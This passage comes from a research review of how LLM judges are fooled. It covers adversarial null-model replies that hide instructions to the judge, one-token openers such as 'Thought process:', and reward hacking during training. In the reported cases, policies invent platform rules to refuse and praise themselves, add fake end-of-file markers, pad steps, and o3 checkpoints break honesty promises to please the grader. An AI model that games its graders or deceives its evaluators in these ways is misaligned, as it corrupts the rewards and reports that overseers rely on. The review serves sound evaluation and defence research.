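These remedies lower *recall*, the share of real successes that the judge recognises. Judges that were harder to fool also missed more real successes, and recall fell by 10 to 20 points under the strongest remedies. The researchers conclude that the remedies mostly make judges stricter, which signal detection theory calls a shift in criterion, and don't improve their ability to tell real progress from invented progress.

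Cai and colleagues got similar results when they tried one-sentence instructions on ten judges. Without those instructions, the judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 24.4% of those with a persuasive one. Telling the judges to be conservative raised the second figure to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. About three-quarters of the gain from the conservative instruction came from two small Gemma models, which also began to reject many more right answers. Only warning the judges that the explanation might bias them raised rejection by less than one percentage point. The warning to the web-agent judges may have worked better because it came with instructions on what to rely on instead.

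### Long reasoning chains

Some models write long reasoning before they answer, which gives a judge much more to read. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge answers with and without this reasoning attached. One question set, Natural Questions, covers short facts, such as when Toyota first came to the United States. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 500 of these questions and got 23.2% right.

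The paper reports mistaken acceptances as a share of all answers. Dividing by the number of wrong or right answers gives the error rates in this table. In each cell, the rate before the arrow is for the answer alone, and the rate after it is for the answer with the reasoning.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50% → 81% | 16% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
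| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

When shown the reasoning behind an answer, Qwen3-14B became more lenient, as most of the image judges did. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter. DeepSeek's agreement with the correct labels rose from 63% to 76%, and Claude's rose from 76% to 84%. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning. For example, when one answer named the wrong woman as the girl in a Green Day video, strong judges found the error in the reasoning.

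Although average agreement improved, the error rates suggest that the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. By the formulas above, Claude's discriminability fell from about 1.9 to 1.6 and DeepSeek's from 1.5 to 1.4, while Claude's criterion rose by about 1.0. Their agreement improved mainly because more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. On an easy set of mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were right, leniency raised agreement instead. Qwen3-14B's agreement rose from 72.6% to 94.0% when it saw the reasoning, the same score a judge would get by accepting every answer.

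The strong judges accepted far more wrong answers with reasoning attached when DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, wrote both the answers and the reasoning. On the same type of factual question, Claude accepted 12% of the wrong answers when it saw them alone and 63% when it also saw the reasoning. GPT-4o's share rose from 17% to 87%. Discriminability fell from about 2.6 to 0.4 for Claude and from 2.5 to 0.7 for GPT-4o. An explanation can therefore make a judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to accept answers in general, so the steady discriminability that Cai and colleagues found does not always hold. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning was more plausible and better organised. Their judges also had to reply at once that they were "certain" or "uncertain", with no room to check the steps in writing.

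Tu and colleagues also tested how much coherence affected the judges' decisions. They inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18%. It fell only to 39% when the facts came at the end. As with the borrowed reasoning in the image study, judges penalised answers for odd surrounding text that had no bearing on whether the answers were right.

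### When the judge can see the disproof

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that explanations can also make judges too suspicious. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who put hints into prompts.) Their five judges checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, such as a low price and good food. Each recommendation either met all the criteria or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the evidence always included a review that revealed the fault.

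The recommendation came with a *procedural trace*, an account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. There were four levels: no trace, a four-step summary, a longer account covering each criterion, and a version that added a claim that the assistant had double-checked the criterion at issue. The double-checking claim was false for faulty recommendations.

The judges rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level of trace detail, and nearly always named the right fault. But they also rejected more of the correct ones. When the reviews didn't identify the restaurant, the judges rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no trace and 60% with the most detailed one. The rate for the worst judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less.

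The judges' stated reasons suggest why. About 60% of the mistaken rejections cited an inability to tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant eliminated that complaint and cut the odds of a mistaken rejection by about two-thirds, which supports these stated reasons. The three open models still rejected more correct work as the trace grew longer, partly because they treated a claim that no review confirmed as false. A detailed trace contains more claims, so such a judge has more to object to.

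Chen and colleagues report that c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. They treat rejection as the positive response, so this fall means the judge became stricter, whereas the drop in the image study meant the opposite. In the notation used above, c rose by 0.64. Discriminability stayed high, at 2.4 with no trace and 2.7 with the most detailed one.

In both the image study and the restaurant study, an explanation could move the criterion a long way while discriminability stayed about the same. The criterion moved in opposite directions, most likely because the claims were easier to check in the restaurant study. Its judges had the disproof in writing and instructions to verify everything, whereas the image judges often couldn't have answered the question themselves. The web agent results are a reason not to rely too much on ease of checking, because the disproof was often in the record and judges still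 accepted the agent's claim. The restaurant study also covers only 19 tasks, and its traces came from templates, so they vary less than real reasoning.

### When should a judge see the reasoning?

A judge's reliance on explanations may not be a fault, since reasoning is legitimate evidence. A sound proof, for example, is the best possible reason to accept a theorem. *Gaming the Judge* offers some support for this view. Removing the agents' original, unaltered reasoning lowered recall for most judges, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. Precision, the share of accepted tasks that really were successes, did not improve much. The reasoning had probably helped the judges understand what the agent's clicks were for.

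But like a judge's rationale, an explanation is useful evidence only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong. In the image study, the same model argued for both right and wrong answers, and seeing its arguments did not clearly make them easier to tell apart. Tu and colleagues add that correct reasoning usually leads to a correct answer, but flawed reasoning often does too, so a judge that rejects every answer with a bad step will reject some right ones. They also point out that checking a long chain of steps is usually harder than checking the answer. A judge that can't check the answer is therefore unlikely to be able to check the steps.

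If only the final answer matters, and the judge can check it against a reference answer or other evidence, it is safest to leave out the reasoning. This takes some care because many models mix the reasoning with the answer. When Cai and colleagues combined the explanation and the answer in one reply, the explanation raised six judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23% of the scale, compared with about 14% when the prompt kept them separate. It is therefore worth separating the answer from the explanation before grading, even when the judge will see both.

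If the reasoning is part of the product, as in a proof or a tutor's explanation, the judge has to see it. It can still grade the final answer in a separate call that leaves the reasoning out, so that a good explanation doesn't earn credit for a wrong result.

Agent records are the hardest case because judges miss real successes without the agent's reasoning and accept false ones with it. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarising the trace for susceptible judges, or having one model check the trace and another judge the result. Another option is to grade each record twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, and send it to a person if the verdicts differ. This would catch failures that a judge marked as successes only because of the reasoning, but none of these four studies tested it.

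Whether to show judges the trace also depends on which mistake is worse. Chen and colleagues work this out for 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, with reviews that don't name the restaurant. Without a trace, the judges would miss 7 faulty recommendations and wrongly reject 195 correct ones. A detailed trace would reduce the misses to zero but raise the wrong rejections to 300. Showing it is therefore worthwhile only if missing a faulty recommendation is at least 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

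## Can an answer with no merit win a high grade?

Researchers have tested judges with responses that contain no answer, such as a blank space. A judge that accepts one is always wrong, so nobody has to grade these responses by hand.

### One reply to every question

AlpacaEval 2.0 was a popular chatbot leaderboard in 2024. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. A model's *win rate* was roughly the share of comparisons it won, and the main ranking used a length-controlled version, which adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024; not the Zheng group that created MT-Bench) entered a "null model", a program that returned the same text whatever the request. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, while the best verified model had 57.5%.

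The null model's raw win rate was 76.9%, and the length adjustment added almost ten points because the model's reply was short. Constant replies adapted to other benchmarks scored higher than the best real models, with 83.0% versus 82.6% on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 versus 8.96 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

Constant replies consisting only of self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons, so these scores don't mean that GPT-4 Turbo preferred empty answers. The successful reply carried instructions to the judge hidden in the candidate's text, which can work on any language model that fails to separate its instructions from the material it is reading. Zheng and colleagues developed this reply without the benchmark's own requests, so keeping those requests secret would not have stopped it. Keeping the exact wording of the judge's prompt secret didn't help much either. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, a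 reply developed on paraphrased prompts still reached a length-controlled win rate of 92% under the real prompt.

In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, xszheng2020 (2024), one of the researchers, asked the benchmark's maintainers to list the result. A maintainer replied that such entries would normally be refused but that this one was useful as a warning. The null model appeared on the leaderboard in October 2024 with "(adversarial)" in its name. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, the leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024. It has no models from 2025 or 2026, and the null model is still at the top. Klu describes Arena-Hard-Auto as better maintained, though a constant reply beat the best real model there too.

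### Empty replies marked correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that much simpler replies could pass, even when the judge had a reference answer. They noticed this when a model they were training with an LLM judge stopped solving problems but was still rewarded. In their tests, they gave the judge a question, the reference answer and a candidate response, and asked whether the response's final answer matched the reference. They instructed the judge to answer no if the solution was unclear or incomplete.

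The candidate answer was always one of ten fixed replies. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six were *openers*, words or phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The roughly 18,000 questions came from two sets on mixed subjects and three mathematics sets: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (a hard competition for high-school students).

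| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

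Developers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to check answers, but General-Verifier still accepted one opener on 87% of AIME questions.

The paper's text gives GPT-4o's false-positive rate as up to 35% for punctuation alone. In the detailed results, that figure is for a blank space, which GPT-4o accepted on 35.9% of GSM8K questions. Its highest rate for a punctuation mark was 24.4%, also on GSM8K. GPT-4o accepted openers more often, including one on 53.6% of the same questions.

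Ordinary tests of a judge can miss this weakness. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5 72B's verdicts agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. Real answers are rarely empty, so a judge can do well on them and still accept two-thirds of empty ones.

Banning specific phrases wouldn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to the English openers and easily found more that worked. GPT-4o accepted one of these as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K questions.

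### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge may work out its own solution and compare that with the reference answer. If the two match, the judge would mark the candidate's answer correct, even though the candidate contributed nothing. They had seen Claude 4 Sonnet do this openly on some questions, against its instructions.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the related hypothesis that judges without a reference answer can grade a factual answer only by solving the problem themselves. Such a judge would compare its solution with the candidate answer, and an empty answer would not match it. The hypothesis therefore explains the false positives only if the judge also compares the wrong two things.

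One way to test the self-solving account is to remove the question, so that the judge has nothing to solve. When the question was removed, Qwen2.5 72B's average false-positive rate fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K, from 79% to 3% on MATH and from 54% to 0% on AIME. The self-solving account predicts these drops, but the shorter prompt may simply have made it easier to notice that the candidate answer was empty. On NaturalReasoning, one of the two mixed-subject sets, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and self-solving can hardly explain the acceptances that remained without a question.

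Zhao and colleagues ran a better test by having four judges write out their reasoning five times per question and taking the majority verdict. The table shows average false-positive rates for a verdict alone, then for the majority verdict with reasoning.

| Judge | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | AIME (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% → 88% | 22% → 52% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88% → 96% | 79% → 81% | 54% → 38% |
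| Llama 3 8B | 79% → 78% | 86% → 43% | 82% → 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83% → 97% | 88% → 83% | 89% → 57% |

When the four judges used reasoning, they all accepted fewer empty replies as the problems got harder. This is strong evidence for self-solving, because a judge that grades its own solution can approve it only if it solved the problem correctly. The format of the reference answers probably doesn't explain the drop, since answers in both GSM8K and AIME are normally whole numbers.

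The verdicts given without reasoning need a different explanation. Llama 3 8B accepted empty replies on 82% of AIME questions, most of which were surely too hard for it to solve, so something other than its own solution must have led it to accept them. GPT-4o's verdicts depended at least partly on the candidate answer, because on GSM8K it accepted one punctuation mark 24.4% of the time and another only 0.3%. A judge that relied only on its own solution would treat the two alike.

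Model size gives weaker support. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the false-positive rate was lowest for the smallest model, rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, dropped at 7 to 14 billion and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues propose a different explanation for each stage:

- The smallest model rejects anything that looks different from the reference.
- The next two notice loose similarities and accept too much.
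- The middle two compare properly.
- The largest two solve the problem themselves.

The smallest model's low rate doesn't show that it judges well, since its agreement with people on real answers was barely above chance. The curve may also be specific to Qwen, because the two Llama models had similar rates despite very different sizes. Once Qwen2.5 7B could reason, it lost its advantage, and its average rate over all five question sets rose from 13% to 40%. It may have resisted empty replies only because it couldn't solve many problems in a single step, not because it compared more carefully.

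Judges sometimes put their own knowledge ahead of the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. Larger models were not reliably better. The typical error was to reject a candidate that matched the reference, not to accept an empty one.

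Judges may not all be fooled for the same reason. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested judges on a much larger pool of short replies that contained no answer, then removed those with formatting codes or words from the judge's prompt. Omni-Judge's false-positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so it had mostly been reacting to the codes and prompt wording. Qwen3 30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because it also accepted replies made of ordinary words.

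### Retraining a judge to reject empty replies

Zhao and colleagues then trained two judges to resist. They started with an existing collection of 160,000 answers, each with its question, a reference answer and a label saying whether it was correct. They added 20,000 examples of answers that go nowhere, made in four steps:

1. Pick a question at random from the collection.
2. Have GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution.
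3. Keep only the first sentence.
4. Label that sentence as incorrect.

For a question about students' donations, the remaining sentence said that the solver had to find the mode, median and average. This is true and relevant, but it doesn't answer any part of the question. None of the ten test replies appeared among the new examples.

The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% on the ten replies, and the 32-billion-parameter one had 0.8%. Their highest rates for any one reply on any question set were 2.9% and 5.4%, respectively. The smaller judge matched GPT-4o's agreement with people on real answers, so it had not learned to reject everything.

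The new examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM is the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original 160,000 answers alone. Its average rate was already down to 1.1%, from 12.6% for the untrained model (which used a different prompt), so most of the drop seems to come from ordinary training in checking answers. Adding the new examples removed the remaining weaknesses, such as an 11.5% rate for the blank space on NaturalReasoning, which fell to 0.1%.

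The protection is good but incomplete. Li and colleagues (not the survey authors of the same name) tried their larger pool on the smaller retrained judge. The judge accepted at least one reply from the pool on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the set. This is a much harder test than the original ten replies because it allows so many attempts per question.

Li and colleagues also retrained judges and found that the variety of examples mattered more than their number. Before retraining, at least one reply from an unfamiliar pool fooled Omni-Judge on about 30% of questions. Training on the ten replies that had fooled judges most often raised that share to 98%. Training instead on ten replies covering nine types lowered it to 4%. Retraining a judge on the worst known cases could therefore make it worse at handling new ones.

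The type of judge may also matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that simple patterns fooled judges that write text in up to 77.9% of cases, while models that output a score directly stayed robust. It also notes that Zhao and colleagues tested their retrained judges only on fixed replies, not as the reward in a training run.

When the judge has a reference answer, an easier remedy is to leave the question out of its prompt. Zhao and colleagues recommend this for mathematics, where the judge can usually compare two final answers without knowing the problem. It is riskier for general questions, because whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing can depend on the question.

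### Do newer judges still fail?

Some newer open models still pass answers with no merit. Li and colleagues gave the original ten replies to more recent judges on four question sets and counted a failure if any of the ten passed. Qwen3 30B failed on 79% to 98% of questions, and Llama 3.3 70B on 33% to 99%. These rates are higher than the averages in the first table partly because a single pass among the ten replies counts as a failure. They also apply only when the reply is the entire answer. When replies from the larger pool followed a real but wrong solution, Qwen and Gemma judges accepted no more than 23%.

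Other results are more encouraging. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) tried one-token replies on five judges that decide whether a security test has succeeded. Three never changed their verdict, and the other two changed it in at most 20% of cases. In the same system, a fixed rule that checked for a marker in the output failed every time.

Reasoning models have also improved at following a reference answer. In the test with wrong reference answers on science questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, although Lee and colleagues did not test empty replies. Better reasoning alone may not be enough, since o1 accepted one opener on 37% of GSM8K questions. There is still little evidence on the strongest models of late 2026, but openers remain a concern. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a November 2026 audit of judges, includes one in its test replies.

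## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge?

If a judge wrongly gives an empty reply a high score, the error affects one score in a benchmark, but during training it also makes the model being trained more likely to write empty replies. This happened in Zhao and colleagues' training run. Raising the judge's reward without doing the intended task better is called *reward hacking*.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

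Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, often eight.
2. The judge grades every answer.
3. A program compares each grade with the others for the same prompt.
4. The program adjusts the policy so that answers above their group's average become more likely and answers below it become less likely.

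The size of the adjustment depends on the answer's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge scores four answers to the same prompt as 4, 6, 6 and 8. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the advantages are −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. If all four had scored 9, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

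The model being trained receives only the judge's score, not the rationale. It learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, whether that is good argument or flattery. The rationale affects training only if writing it changed the score.

### A stronger judge as the standard

On the many tasks with no answer key, it is hard to tell whether a policy has improved or has only learned what its judge scores highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. This judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and small Qwen 3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Those small judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. The standard judge also graded the policies on 1,000 separate prompts,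 but those grades were not used in training.

The small non-reasoning judges learned to give only a score. The reasoning judges, also small, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer their scores were to gpt-oss-120b's. With both kinds of judge, the policy's reward was the judge's expected score, which separates answers more finely than the single digit a judge outputs.

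The table shows how well each judge agreed with the standard judge on ordinary answers, and what happened to the policies trained with it. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, and it also works for scores.

| Small judge | Agreement | Standard judge's grade for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 0.88 | Fell by the end of training |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 0.90 | Fell by the end of training |
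| Reasoning, 4B, without imitation | 0.85 | Stayed low |
| Reasoning, 4B, with imitation | 0.86 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, with imitation | 0.89 | Rose to a high level |

How often a judge agreed with the standard judge on ordinary answers poorly predicted the quality of the policies trained with it. The non-reasoning 14B judge agreed with the standard judge slightly more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but policies trained with the 14B judge got much lower grades from the standard judge.

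### When the judge gave only a score

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from those judges. The standard judge's grades for these policies rose at first and then dropped. This happened with non-reasoning judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although policies trained with larger judges peaked higher and started hacking later.

Liu and colleagues tried two common remedies for reward hacking, and neither worked. The first was a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its original behaviour. They tested four strengths with the 14B judge, and the policies hacked the reward every time. The second was to give the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 0.42 to 0.61 and a trained judge's from 0.88 to 0.90, but policies still learned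 to exploit the trained judge.

### When the judge reasoned first

Looking only at the scores, training with reasoning judges that had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b appeared to work. The training reward and the standard judge's grade both rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B refused, citing an invented platform rule against writing text. It added a line marking the end of the response, followed by a comment that the response had correctly refused. Then it set out the rule, which banned essays, 350-word texts and advice about habits, and praised the refusal again. The researchers read more than 100 of the policy's answers, and it used the same strategy in all of them.

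The standard judge gave this answer a 9. Its instructions were to check for content written to win a high score and to treat any such answer as very poor. In its reasoning, it accepted the invented rule as real and concluded that refusing was right and that the answer contained nothing adversarial. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but the judge still missed it.

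The judge's explanation may well be faithful, since the invented rule probably did decide the score. But a faithful explanation can still rest on a false premise, and here the candidate supplied that premise.

Imitating the standard judge's reasoning seems to have been crucial. The 4B judge trained without it had almost the same agreement as the one trained with it (0.85 against 0.86), but policies trained with that judge never got high grades from the standard judge. Longer reasoning also mattered, as judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's shorter reasoning produced policies that got lower grades from it. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the standard judge's reasoning makes a small judge more effective. But the small judge may have copied the standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that a trick that worked on one also worked on the other. Their experiment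 can't separate these explanations, because it measured quality with a judge that the policy had learned to fool.

### A refusal near the top of a leaderboard

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with a baseline model's on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, which has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts on subjects such as software and mathematics. The scores below are win rates adjusted for style.

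| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pointwise judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

On creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave its own answers a lower win rate than it gave the policy that had learned to refuse. That policy did much worse on the hard prompts, and policies based on two other models did not reach the same level on this benchmark.

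The pairwise row comes from a second experiment, in which the small judge chose the better of two answers. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so training took about six times as long as with pointwise scores. A non-reasoning judge again led to severe reward hacking, while a reasoning judge led to a policy that scored close to o3 on both parts of the benchmark.

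This policy instead wrote false end-of-file markers, praised its own answer and added requirements to the user's request that its answer then met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own and mark the other answer down for not meeting them. The trick worked even though the benchmark's instructions for hard prompts tell the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it is given.

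### Judges that check each step

A model can also learn to fool a judge that checks its solution step by step. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained such judges for mathematics and used them to reward a 7-billion-parameter policy. At first, the policy learned to end its answer with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The judge evaluated the added problem and gave perfect scores, while the policy's accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

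Giving credit for individual steps created new openings. One version of the reward was

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong solution with four good steps and one bad step earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy splits each good step into four, it earns 0.4 × 16/17 ≈ 0.38 for the same mathematics. The policy did learn to split simple operations into many small steps. Under another formula, which divided the credit by the number of steps, it learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

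Simple format rules stopped the policy from adding solved problems. A solution received no reward unless it had exactly one marked answer and no text after it. With those rules in place, the judge's explanations were useful. A policy trained with a judge that explained its assessment of each step averaged 41.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 33.5% for a judge that gave only a verdict and 38% for checking final answers against a key. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so the lead over the answer key could amount to about three problems.

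### Which weakness does a policy find first?

A judge may have many weaknesses, but a policy can learn to exploit one only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* combines the two conditions in a measure called *exposure*:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

This is the expected number of rewarded answers with that pattern in one training step. Suppose the policy generates 256 answers per step. Pattern A appears in 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Pattern B appears in 0.5%, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

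| | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 2% | 60% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 |
| Pattern B | 0.5% | 90% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 1.2 |

The judge is weaker against B, but the policy should learn A first because A earns more than twice as many rewards at the start.

To test this, the researchers planted 14 known patterns, such as a lone "{", the opener "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct, in the fine-tuning data of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these rates between runs. They then trained the policy on mathematics problems for 300 steps. The only reward was the verdict of a judge that could compare each answer with a reference.

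At least one pattern caught on in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first to catch on was the pattern with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners, and the pattern with the higher exposure won all six.

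Exposure also predicts fairly well when a pattern will catch on. The formula fitted to the main runs predicts that a pattern with an exposure of 3.1 will catch on after about 90 steps. In one of the two-pattern runs, a pattern with an exposure of 3.3 caught on at step 60; the formula had predicted step 82.

### Accurate judges that were easy to exploit

The researchers also measured how often seven judges accepted each pattern as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. The table shows three of the judges, with the results of their training runs on hard problems.

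| Judge | Accuracy on the policy's real attempts | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" | Runs in which a pattern caught on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | 63% | 61% | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 13% | 37% | 1 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 98.5% | 0.4% or less | 0.4% or less | 0 of 3 |

The first judge's developers made it by training the second further to check answers. The extra training made it more accurate on real attempts but easier to exploit. xVerify, the smallest of the three judges, resisted every pattern.

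Newer judges also varied. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 85% of the problems but accepted almost no other pattern. In a separate check, Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of the problems.

### Why hard problems make it worse

All 12 runs in which a pattern caught on used hard problems, which the starting policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easier problems was affected. The advantage formula suggests why. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer has an advantage of

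√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

On a hard problem, an empty reply may be the only one of eight replies that the judge accepts, which gives it an advantage of about 2.5. On an easy problem where the judge accepts six of the eight, an empty reply among the six gets an advantage of only about 0.5. In the actual runs, the average advantage of empty replies was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources.

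This is awkward for developers, because hard problems are also where a policy has most to learn.

### What exposure cannot predict

Exposure predicts which pattern catches on first, but a different one may dominate later. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the pattern that led at first had been replaced by the other by step 300, and in each case the judge accepted the replacement more often. Once pattern A fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to A's acceptance rate, so A gains little. If the judge accepts pattern B more often, B can still beat that average as long as the policy sometimes produces it.

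For the same reason, blocking one pattern at a time gives little protection. When the researchers added a rule that rejected the winning pattern, another became common only 10 or 20 training steps later than the first had.

The experiment covers only one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that the researchers had planted. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns, and no pattern became common in the three control runs. But a policy can also develop a strategy that nobody planted, as the refusal trick that fooled gpt-oss-120b shows. A list of fixed phrases would probably have missed that trick, because the policy that used it invented a new rule for each request.

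### Models that come to favour the grader

A policy can learn a trick that raises its score without representing the judge at all. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A "grader" here is any automated process that scores the model, including an LLM judge.

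Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Teaching these preferences through training made the models less likely to see them as part of a test, as some models do when the preferences are stated in a prompt.

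The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. One test made them choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
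| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate set of 14 coding tests, the documents described style preferences, such as double or single quotation marks. The models sided with the grader more as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

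Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. On average, gpt-oss-120b shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, while a version trained to hack its rewards shifted 86 points.

These results concern unfinished models, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. But they point to a problem that fixing a judge's known weaknesses would not solve. A reward-seeking policy will behave honestly if it predicts that the judge now rewards honesty, and it may stop if it comes to predict that the judge rewards something else. Good grades from the judge therefore don't guarantee that the policy will stay honest.

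Reading the model's reasoning catches only some reward-seeking. In tests designed to reveal it, two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but did what it would supposedly reward in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of cases, then, they did this without mentioning the grader.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

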